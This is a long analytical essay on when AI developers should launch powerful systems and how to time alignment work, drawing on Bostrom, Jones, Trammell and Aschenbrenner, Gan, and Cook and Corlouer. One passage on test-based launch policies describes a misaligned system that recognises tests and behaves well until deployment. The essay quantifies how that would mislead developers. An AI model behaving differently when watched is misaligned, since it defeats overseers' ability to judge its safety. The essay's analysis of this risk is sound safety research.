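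Existing people would also want different delays. In Bostrom's model, someone with 60 years left to live would want to wait about 13 years at a k of 10 percent, while someone with 8 years left would want to launch at once. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay. Many people care about their grandchildren, which favours waiting, but others care about their parents, which favours launching sooner, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He acknowledges that people may have preferences about future generations, but leaves these out of the calculation.

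### Go fast, then pause briefly

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady, and both rules can mislead when it isn't. Suppose research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year for five years, reaching 30 percent, and then slows to 1 percent a year. Under the person-affecting rule, the developer would then launch immediately because further waiting lowers the risk so little, while under Binder's rule it would wait another 120 years.

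If safety progress is slow at first and then speeds up, a developer that looks only at the current rate will launch too soon. At a rate of 1 percent a year, launching immediately gives people now alive an expected 700 years of life. But if the rate rose to 100 percent after three years, launching about six years from now would give them about 1,180. The developer therefore has to consider how fast safety research will be later. People who want to do alignment research early and people who want to wait for better models also disagree about this.

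Bostrom divides the wait into phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build the dangerous system, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), so researchers study weaker systems and safety progress is moderate. In Phase 2, the developer has built AGI but delays deploying it. Researchers can now examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects progress in this phase to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several more years, and very slow after that.

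In one of his scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years and the risk falls by 10 percent a year. In Phase 2, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. He assumed these numbers rather than estimating them. If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, the risk is about 30 percent when Phase 2 starts. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fastest periods, and cuts the risk to about 15 percent.

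Under the same assumptions about people's preferences, but with steady progress of 10 percent a year, the developer would pause for 3.4 years and launch at a risk of about 21 percent. Rapid progress at the start of Phase 2 therefore makes the pause shorter and more productive.

It also gives the developer a reason to hurry through Phase 1, and Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he lets the developer bring Phase 2 forward, the best launch date is 4.1 years from now, almost a year before the dangerous system would otherwise have existed. The launch risk is then about 20 percent. That is safer than launching after five years without a pause, but more dangerous than keeping to the original schedule and pausing for 1.3 years. The developer accepts the higher risk so that people get the benefits sooner.

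The advice to go fast and pause only briefly depends on counting only people now alive. Under Binder's rule, with b still at 0.1 percent, the pause in this scenario would last nearly 39 years. The rapid early progress would cut the risk to about 15 percent, and the developer would then keep pausing through the slow periods until the risk was below 5 percent.

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that the developer can shorten Phase 1 without slowing safety research, but a developer with limited compute and staff might have to take them from alignment work to reach Phase 2 sooner. The risk would then be higher at the start of the pause. If the existing system turned out to be less useful for safety research than Bostrom expects, the developer would have hurried without getting the expected benefit.

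The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it, which could rise if systems close to AGI help people make biological weapons or trigger a war. In the same scenario, doubling the death rate from the start of Phase 2 leaves the best pause at 1.3 years for a 50 percent initial risk, but shortens it from 3 years to 1.3 for an 80 percent risk. If medicine instead cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause for the 50 percent case would grow to 6.1 years. Bostrom also models a developer that tests the system while it waits, and lists ways a badly run pause could do harm. He doesn't treat any of these dates as policy advice.

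### When to stop using dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks when society should stop using an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his simple model, each year of use brings growth of *g* but carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Using the AI for T years therefore multiplies each person's consumption by e^(gT), while humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−δT).

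To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple, *v*, of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States it is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The multiple increases as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when

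v = g/δ

Jones sets growth at 10 percent a year and the extinction hazard at 1 percent, a figure he says is "completely made up". With these numbers, society should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, as with logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit fades faster, with a standard measure of risk aversion at 2 instead of 1, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

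When the hazard is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5. This is below the current value of 6, so society should never start using the AI, whichever measure it adopts. Nobody can measure the hazard, yet doubling it from 1 to 2 percent reduces the recommended period of use from 40 years to zero.

Jones finds an exception when AI also helps people live longer. Society may then reasonably accept much larger risks, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra consumption does and can be compared directly with the years a catastrophe would take away. This explains much of the contrast with Bostrom, who tolerates high risks because nearly all the benefits in his model are extra years of life. A developer that expects AI to bring wealth but little progress against ageing should be far more cautious than Bostrom's dates imply.

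Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also question how much risk the benefits can justify. They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a lot to lower the risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if that risk could not be brought to zero. The planner accepts the risk of extinction only if well-being can increase without limit as people get richer, and even then would pay a lot for safety. They conclude that the world invests far too little in alignment research. This supports shifting effort more directly than any of the launch dates do, although it doesn't show how much safety the extra money would buy.

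In Jones's simple model, the AI never becomes safer with time, and society faces no further danger after stopping. The model therefore leaves out what a developer could learn during a pause and the state hazard the developer would face.

### How slower development can raise total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the case where stopping isn't safe. It begins with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, which is state hazard applied to technology as a whole. As with a single developer's models, passing through a dangerous level faster lowers the cumulative hazard.

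If development stops permanently at any level where the hazard is above zero, catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining the world returned to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

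Their argument also affects Binder's rule, because during a delay society still lives with any dangerous AI it already has. If existing models and other causes together created a background hazard of 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the best delay at a k of 10 percent would fall from 39 years to 17, and the acceptable launch risk would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent. A developer considering a long pause therefore needs to estimate the state hazard of the models that would stay in use, and reduce it if possible.

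Faster development leaves step hazard unchanged here too, as long as each experiment carries a fixed risk. But the risk may grow disproportionately when people run many experiments at once. In that case faster growth adds to the danger, according to a later version of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The growth rate that minimises total risk is then finite, but still above zero as long as there is any state hazard. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

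They expect growth to make the world safer eventually because new technology can provide protection and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. In their model, the hazard can rise at first and later fall, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. But they accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse this result, and the argument works only if a society spends its wealth on safety.

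They also point out that their basic argument applies only when all technologies speed up together, including protective ones. Suppose the hazard is the danger from technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology develops. If the danger grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over time is finite and humanity may survive. If faster development makes the danger grow as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

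A developer that moves compute from capability scaling to alignment research slows the source of danger and speeds up the protection against it. The finding that balanced acceleration lowers risk is therefore a weak argument against such a shift. It is a stronger argument against a pause in which the freed compute goes to customers, because safety research then gains only time while existing models remain in use.

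## Allowing for the chance that no fix exists

The delay calculations above assume that alignment research makes AI steadily safer. But there may be no fix to find, in which case research could go on for years and produce nothing. Suppose a developer believes with probability q that a fix exists for the system it wants to build. If one does exist, research finds it at a constant rate r, so the chance of not having found it after t years is e^(−rt). The developer can't observe directly whether a fix exists, but the longer research goes without finding one, the less likely it should think it is that one exists.

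### What failure teaches

If no fix exists, research is certain to fail. If one exists, research still fails for t years with probability e^(−rt). At the outset, then, the developer gives probability 1 − q to failing because there is nothing to find, and qe^(−rt) to failing even though there is. After t years without success, only these two possibilities remain, and the developer's belief that a fix exists should be

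q e^(−rt) / (1 − q + q e^(−rt))

Suppose the developer starts out 60 percent confident that a fix exists and r is 0.3 a year, so finding an existing fix takes a little over three years on average. After five years of failure, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the developer's confidence falls to 0.134 / (0.4 + 0.134), or about 25 percent. Planning on a fix arriving amounts to setting q to 1, and under the formula no amount of failure would change that belief.

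How much the developer learns from failure depends on r. If r were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the same five years would lower its belief that a fix exists only from 60 to 54 percent, because research that slow would probably have failed even if a fix existed. A commenter made a similar point under *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a forum post from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses. The commenter argued that unsolved problems always look impossible, and that people had so far tried almost nothing.

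The developer won't know r either. Suppose it thinks that, if a fix exists, r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.05. After five years of failure, its belief in a fix falls to about 43 percent instead of 25, but most of that 43 percent is for a fix that research would find slowly. The decision to continue depends on the chance of success in the near future, which falls from about 10 percent a year to less than 5.

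The formula also treats research as all or nothing. In practice, partial results can raise the developer's belief a little before any fix arrives.

### When to stop searching

Let G be the gain from a fix, measured against the best thing the developer could do without one, and let c be the yearly cost of continuing the search. This cost includes research spending and any harm from waiting. Over the next short period, the search succeeds at a rate of q × r, where q is now the current belief. The developer should continue while

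q × r × G > c

This rule covers only the immediate future, but that is enough if r, G and c stay the same. Without a success, q can only fall, so a search that isn't worth continuing today won't be worth resuming later. If better models speed up research, r will rise, and a developer that has stopped may have good reason to start again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix is worth 100 units more than the fallback and that searching costs 5 units a year. With r at 0.3, the developer should stop when its belief that a fix exists falls to 5/(0.3 × 100), or about 17 percent. Starting from 60 percent, it reaches that point after about 6.7 years. At the outset, the chance that a fix exists but the developer gives up before finding it is 8 percent.

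The search should last longest when the rate of discovery, r, is intermediate. In this example, the search isn't worth starting if r is below about 0.08. It should last up to 4 years if r is 0.1 and up to 7.5 years if r is 0.2, but only up to 3.4 years if r is 1, because failure then becomes convincing evidence much sooner that no fix exists.

Economists call this type of problem an exponential bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models players who divide their time between a safe machine with a known payout and a risky one that either pays at random intervals or never pays at all. A single payout proves that the risky machine is good. Players who see none grow more pessimistic and eventually switch to the safe machine. When several players can watch one another's results, they experiment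 too little, because each would rather let the others do it. Developers that share their alignment research have a similar incentive to leave the work to others.

A developer can also search faster by spending more. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* guesses that progress grows with the square root of spending, so twenty times the money would achieve 22 years of progress in 5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the running cost comes from waiting and how much from research. Suppose that twenty times the money raises r from 0.067 to 0.3 and that a fix is still worth 100 units. If waiting accounts for 4.9 units a year and ordinary research for only 0.1, the slow search is worthwhile only if the developer is at least 75 percent confident that a fix exists, while the fast search requires only 23 percent. If waiting accounts for nothing and ordinary research for 1 unit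 a year, the slow search requires 15 percent and the fast one 67 percent. A developer who is 60 percent confident should therefore spend heavily in the first case and search slowly in the second.

The forum post also argues that it is very important to find out whether alignment efforts can work, and to show the answer in a way that outsiders can check. In the example with G at 100 and c at 5, the search has an average net value of about 30 units. A developer that knew from the start whether a fix existed would search only if it did, which would raise the average to about 50. That knowledge is therefore worth about 20 units, enough to cover four more years of searching. The impossibility theorems published so far don't provide it.

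### Two meanings of giving up

When a developer stops searching for a fix, it either leaves the system unbuilt or builds it without one. The same loss of confidence can therefore lead one developer to stop permanently and another to launch a dangerous system.

The fallback also changes what the search costs. If the alternative to a fix is never building, people live and die in the same way whether or not the search continues. The only cost is the research itself, so the developer can keep searching even when it has little hope. (This assumes that the models already in use are safe enough to live with.)

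If the alternative to searching is to build anyway at a 50 percent risk, people alive today could expect an average of 700 more years from an immediate launch, half of the 1,400 that Bostrom assumes after a success. In each year of searching, 2.5 percent of them die, which lowers that average by 17.5 years. They also live one year in the meantime, so the net loss is 16.5 years per person. A fix would add 700 years. The developer should therefore search while q × r × 700 is greater than 16.5. With r at 0.3, it should stop searching and launch once its belief that a fix exists falls to about 8 percent.

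The same calculation for other risks, starting from a belief of 60 percent, gives the following results:

| Risk of building without a fix | Belief at which to give up | Longest search | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 3.8 years | Build |
| 50% | 8% | 9.6 years | Build |
| 90% | 0.7% | 18 years | Build |
| Above 97% | None, if research is cheap | No limit | Never build |

The developer needs to estimate both how likely a fix is to exist and how risky it would be to launch without one. If the developer would build the system even without a fix, bad news about alignment research brings the launch forward, because there is less reason to wait. Binder's rule also, oddly, leads to an earlier launch when research makes no progress. Bostrom notes a corner case in which the developer should never launch, because the initial risk is extremely high and safety improves little or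 not at all.

These thresholds, like Bostrom's launch dates, depend on counting only people alive today and on assuming that superintelligence would greatly extend their lives. If it extended them only a little, never building it would be the better fallback even at much lower levels of risk. A developer that also counts future generations has more to lose from a failed launch, so it should search longer for a fix before building without one, and may refuse to build without one.

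### How much belief a pause needs

A short pause is a smaller commitment than a search lasting years, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower belief. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan values a month's pause at mA − w. Here A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the proportion of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the current model's state hazard during that month. If research achieves nothing, the developer loses w and gains nothing in return. With a probability q that research works, the average value of the pause is

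q(mA − w) + (1 − q)(−w) = qmA − w

The pause therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe if q is greater than w/(mA).

Gan's illustrative scenario covers the AI Futures Project's 18 months of full-speed progress. At the start, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.00235, so the developer needs a belief of only about 2 percent. The hazard ahead is large and the current model is still fairly safe. Later the current model becomes dangerous and there is less hazard left for research to prevent, so the required belief rises. Gan doesn't report these break-even beliefs, but the paper's formulas imply them:

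| Start of pause | All compute to customers | Safety research at its usual 5% | Capability compute moved to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Month 6 | 9% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Month 12 | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| Month 14 | 69% | 35% | 16% |
| Month 15 | Never pays | 57% | 26% |
| Month 16 | Never pays | Never pays | 52% |

With safety research at its usual share, the break-even belief reaches 100 percent at month 15.9. After that, a pause adds danger even if research works. The first column includes some learning because Gan assumes that a developer learns from studying the models it has in use.

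The developer whose belief that research works fell to 25 percent after five years of failure would still have reason to pause at any time in roughly the first 13 months. A year-long pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share, cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent if research works and raises it to about 76 percent if it doesn't. Given a 25 percent chance that research works, the pause lowers the risk by about 8 percentage points on average.

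These figures include only the risk of catastrophe, not the services that customers lose or the possibility that a rival overtakes the developer. They are also based on the assumption that research gives no protection if no fix exists. If it gives some even then, a pause requires less confidence that a fix exists.

The scenario also assumes that developing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk whether or not research works. In another version, Gan keeps the models' underlying hazards fixed, so the risk rises to 99.6 percent if research does nothing. Pausing then loses little if research fails, and the break-even belief at month 12 falls from 17 percent to about 1 percent. The break-even belief for a late pause therefore depends heavily on how dangerous development would be without a fix.

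The formula also assumes that the developer resumes at the same pace as before. If its compute keeps growing during the pause, it can move through the later, more dangerous levels faster. With this growth, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if research does nothing, so the pause is worthwhile whatever the developer believes about whether a fix exists. If research does nothing, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that starts at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. The benefit of an early pause could disappear if rapid progress afterwards is disproportionately dangerous.

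Other kinds of shift make sense at different levels of confidence that safety research will work. Gan models compute floors that give 25 percent of compute to safety and leave only 7.7 percent for capability research. These floors lower the risk by 58.6 points if safety research works as the scenario assumes and raise it by 5.4 points if it does nothing, so they reduce the average risk if the chance that the research works is above about 8 percent. A rule that makes developers use 21-month-old models for their research lowers the risk by 6.8 points if safety research works and raises it by 16.8 points if it does nothing, so that chance must be above about 71 percent for the rule to reduce the average risk. A developer that takes compute for safety research only from what it uses to serve customers doesn't raise the risk if the research fails, because capability advances at the same pace as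 before.

### Letting test results set the date

So far the developer has learned only from whether research succeeds, but it can also learn by testing the system. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models a developer that has built AGI but doesn't know how dangerous it is. The chance that an immediate launch causes catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developer considers all seven equally likely.

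Safety research lowers the system's true risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time this research removes another 20 percent of the remaining risk, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment. The developer then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the seven possibilities. About every 18 days, it decides whether to launch or wait. Bostrom works backwards from the end of the period to find the best choice for every date and belief, and compares this policy with the best fixed pause.

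By the first test, safety research has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a pass should lower the developer's estimate to about 24 percent and a failure should raise it to about 64 percent. After three passes in a row, the estimate would be about 9 percent, compared with 26 percent from the same research without tests. A single test does little to distinguish moderate risks, since a system with a 10 percent risk passes only slightly more often than one with a 20 percent risk. The tests are better at exposing extremely dangerous systems.

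Bostrom finds that the best policy usually involves a short wait. The developer typically launches within a year or two if the system's initial risk is low, and later if it is high. On average, testing leaves people better off than the best fixed pause. Depending on the scenario, it allows either an earlier launch or a safer one. The gains are small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes to modelling choices, including tests that are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that real tests could also help researchers decide what to work on, and that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

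The tests depend on safety progress, so they become rare when progress slows. In the Phase 2 scenario described earlier, the first three tests come after about 2, 7 and 18 months, and the fourth after 3.6 years. A developer whose research achieved nothing would never run a test. Its only evidence would be the lack of progress, which Bostrom's model rules out by fixing the rate of progress in advance.

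Repeated failures don't necessarily stop the launch either. After three failures in a row, the estimated risk would be about 47 percent, far below the 97 percent limit in Bostrom's simplest model. The limit would be about 61 percent with the preferences he assumes in the testing model, which include discounting the future and some risk aversion. The developer would wait for more progress but still expect to launch eventually.

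The policy also relies on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. A misaligned system that recognises a test could behave well until launch, and developers already find that some models are aware of being tested. Suppose that systems with an initial risk of 80 percent or more always pass, while the others behave as Bostrom assumes. After three passes, the developer would estimate the risk at 9 percent, but the true risk would be about 27 percent. The developer would then launch early on results that did not justify it, which could not happen under a fixed pause.

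A developer can include this possibility in its beliefs. If it starts by assigning a 20 percent chance that dangerous systems can fool its tests, three passes should leave its risk estimate at about 14 percent instead of 9. It should also raise that 20 percent to about 32, because three straight passes are more likely if dangerous systems can fool the tests. A minimum pause that no test result can shorten would give further protection, but it would also delay the launch of a safe system.

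## How early to start when the arrival date is unknown

The calculations so far mostly concern a dangerous system that a developer can already build, or will be able to build on a known date. In practice nobody knows the date, so a developer can easily start too late or too early.

Forecasts from 2026 vary widely. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord could not rule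 out arrival within nine months.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which safety work people should do early. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. People who work on it early may choose the wrong problem or solve one that others would have solved anyway, and they lack the tools that later researchers will have. Ord found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

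Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction prevents more wasted effort than a late one. The sooner training and better organisation happen, the longer people benefit from them. Recruitment can grow exponentially, because some recruits bring in others, and Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. The growth slows once the people easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

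Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth. Some research has to be done in stages, each building on the results of the one before, so adding people can't speed it up much. He was least certain about this reason because he didn't know how many years ahead such work has to begin. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should first set a direction and build the field, and leave most research on specific dangers for later. Some of that research would still be needed early, to find out whether a danger is real and to win academic credibility. The surveys he cited in 2014 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 25 to 35 years. His own median is now about 12 years, with a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five. Because much less time is left to build the field, the same reasoning now supports doing more research on specific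 dangers than it did in 2014.

### Why early dates deserve extra weight

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued that people should prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify. If dangerous AI arrives early, only the people working now can help, so each of them makes a larger difference than if it arrives late, after many people have had decades to work on the problem.

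How much larger depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. An extra researcher-year is then worth ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000. Let S be the case where AI arrives within 20 years and L the case where it takes 20 to 70. The value of extra work on S compared with L is

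v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected a few estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median answers give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

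This assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite, that all work attracts more work and both fields keep growing exponentially. A 1 percent boost today then remains a 1 percent boost whenever AI arrives, so early dates lose their advantage. The comparison depends instead on how much work each field has already had, and the median answers make work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. Individual answers varied so widely that the first model's ratio is 0.12 when the lowest ones are combined and 153 when the highest are.

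Early arrival looks much more likely now. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 63 percent chance of arrival before January 2033 and 37 percent afterwards, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 0.22. But early dates deserve extra weight only while few people are preparing for them. Ord thinks governments, civil society and academics should prepare more for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing on it too much and neglecting projects that need five years or more.

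A commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagrees and thinks most people should focus on early arrival. The commenter gives a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and argues that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. The claim that early work stays useful is plausible for a method of testing models, but less so for a rushed solution that makes strong assumptions about the first dangerous system.

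### A spending schedule for a funder

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, work out how much a funder should spend each year. They use optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole schedule at once. Their funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

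Here p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well, given the preparation done by then. The last term gives less weight to later dates because some other catastrophe may make the work useless before then. With the discount rate d at 2 percent a year, a success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as one in 2022.

Unspent money grows. Money that the funder spends buys either safety research or influence over AI developers. With Cook and Corlouer's preferred values, the stock of research R changes at the rate

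dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

where x is yearly spending on research. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling the spending produces only 23 percent more research, and existing results lose about 3 percent of their value each year. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation does little at first, then a great deal, then little again. Cook and Corlouer represent easy, medium and hard problems by a 25, 10 or 4 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, with a flatter curve for harder problems. They recommend spending roughly these shares of the funder's money each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030:

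| Difficulty | Median arrival 8 years away | 18 years away | 28 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The table gives ranges because their paper has slightly different figures in different places. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3 percent a year. Ord's median, measured from late 2026, falls between the first two columns, and Kokotajlo's is closer than any date in the table.

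The arrival date has the largest effect. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near but slower spending if it is far off, because in that case the funder can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. A larger budget, a higher discount rate or returns that diminish more slowly also favour spending sooner, while slower investment growth favours spending less each year.

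Cook and Corlouer assumed that the money was growing by 20 percent a year and that this would slow to 8.5 percent. More than half of the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt a few weeks after they published. Most of the other inputs are guesses too. Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". When he later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6 percent a year. That range is probably the better guide, and it is still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

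The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm" that gives the funder the exact arrival date. If the alarm comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10 percent of its money in that time, U rises by 36 percent. With a year's notice and 20 percent of the money, it rises by 56 percent. They also found that with an alarm, the funder does best to spend faster beforehand, but in notes on the later simulation they expected the opposite. One critic pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm seemed to depend on whether money was measured in dollars or in millions, which must be a mistake. Cook replied that the error doesn't affect the main results, which don't use the alarm, but it may affect the gains of 36 and 56 percent.

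### Two objections

The same critic argued that the model suits only someone who controls the whole safety budget. A funder who controls part of it has to consider that others may spend less when it spends more. Cook called this a fair point, but thought that people who fund work on AI risk have similar enough goals to act as one, and that their work has little effect on what AI developers do. A developer can't give the same answer, because it controls only its own research and its rivals may respond by doing less alignment work or by racing harder.

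The other objection concerns an alternative model in Cook and Corlouer's appendix, in which the safety community has a stock of skills, people and trust that it can draw on for preparations that quickly go out of date. The community does best if it starts drawing most heavily on that stock after the most likely arrival date. One reader wondered whether this result was strange enough to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better as long as the community's capacity grows faster than the chance of arrival falls.

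The result is also less strange than it sounds, because the most likely year can come well before the median. Kokotajlo, for example, considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. Still, a developer that followed such a plan would be poorly prepared in about a quarter of cases. Cook and Corlouer also assigned almost no probability to arrival in the first few years, and they say a higher probability would raise early spending.

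In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, spending peaks earlier. The recommended rate is zero while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, about 3 percent a year near the median date, and lower after that. The rates are low partly because money left over once AGI exists also has value in the model. Under the 2026 forecasts, AGI is no longer very unlikely to arrive this decade, so neither main model supports waiting.

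### From money to staff and compute

Cook notes that the model covers money, research and influence but not labour. A developer can't save compute the way a funder saves money, because a chip left idle this month does no extra work next month. The nearest equivalent is to use the compute for capability scaling, earn more from customers and buy more chips later. But capability scaling brings dangerous capability closer, whereas Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder's choices don't affect when it arrives, so their reasons for saving don't justify scaling first and doing safety research later. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* complains that Anthropic and others use the possibility of early arrival to justify getting to the frontier, and then push the frontier forward.

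The time it takes to train people matters more to a developer than to a funder. A developer that plans to move hundreds of engineers to alignment when danger is close has to train many of them beforehand, because they need time to learn the work. Such slow investments can still be worthwhile when the date is uncertain. Ord points out that if there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives before a five-year project pays off, the project keeps 80 percent of its expected value.

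Research that has to happen in sequence is also hard to speed up with money. Under Cook and Corlouer's formula, ignoring the loss of old results, doing three years of research in one year would take about 39 times the annual spending, or 13 times the total. If each stage can't start without the results of the one before, no amount of money would be enough.

A disadvantage of starting early is that results go out of date. Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. That implies a loss of about 4 to 15 percent a year, so the 3 percent in their model is slightly optimistic. Ord notes that neither large language models nor transformers, the type of network behind them, existed nine years before he wrote.

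### A three-year project and two arrival dates

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a developer is considering an alignment project with three one-year stages that it must complete in order. Dangerous capability will arrive at the start of either 2030 or 2038, the years in which Kokotajlo's and Ord's medians fall. If the developer starts immediately, it finishes just in time for the early date, but if it starts a year later, it misses that date however much it spends.

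First suppose that it can do the project only once, either now or from 2035. Let p be the chance of early arrival, and let s be the share of their value that results from 2030 keep until 2038. If fresh results are worth 1, starting now is worth p + (1 − p)s on average, and waiting is worth 1 − p. Starting now is better when

p > (1 − s)/(2 − s)

| How results age | Value left in 2038 | Chance of early arrival needed to start now |
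|---|---|---|
| Lose 3% a year | 78% | 18% |
| Lose 15% a year | 27% | 42% |
| Keep a tenth of their value | 10% | 47% |
| Become worthless | 0% | 50% |

A developer that puts the chance of early arrival at 20 percent, close to Ord's figure for the next five years, should start now only if the results lose value slowly. A developer that puts it at 50 percent, as Kokotajlo's median implies, should start now unless the results would be worthless by 2038, in which case starting now and waiting are equally good.

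A developer receives new compute every year, so it can usually do an alignment project now and repeat it in 2035 if necessary. The early project then only has to justify the resources it uses. Suppose having results in time lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, after allowing for the chance that no fix exists. With a 20 percent chance of early arrival, starting now lowers the overall risk by 2 points, even if every result is worthless by 2038. Uncertainty about the arrival date is therefore a poor reason to wait if the developer has the resources for both projects.

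Even with a reliable one-year warning, the developer couldn't start any later, because it would still have to complete the first two stages before the warning came. But it could postpone the third stage until then and carry it out on models much closer to the dangerous ones. Work that many people can do at once, such as running large numbers of tests, can also wait for the warning if the developer has already trained the staff to do it.

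## Relying on a single backstop

A developer that leaves alignment work until later expects to have a backstop, something to fall back on if its early work turns out to be too little. The backstop might be future AI systems that find the fix, or governments that stop AI development in an emergency. Counting on one may be reasonable, but many plans treat it as certain, which can make a late shift to alignment research look much safer than it is.

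### From oil to carbon removal

The term "backstop" comes from energy economics. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, asked how quickly the world should use up its cheap oil, gas and coal. He expected a "backstop technology", nuclear power from breeder or fusion reactors, to replace them eventually, using fuel so abundant that scarcity would stop mattering.

In his simplest example, a country makes electricity from a fixed stock of oil that is free to extract, and switches to nuclear power when the oil runs out. At the switch, oil is worth as much as the nuclear power that replaces it. The value of leaving a unit of oil in the ground today is that price, discounted back from the switch date:

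y = p × e^(−rT)

Here p is the price of power from the backstop, r is the interest rate and T is the number of years until the switch. At 10 percent interest, oil is worth about a tenth of the backstop price if the switch is 23 years away, and a hundredth if it is 46 years away. A country that is sure of a distant backstop can therefore burn its oil freely.

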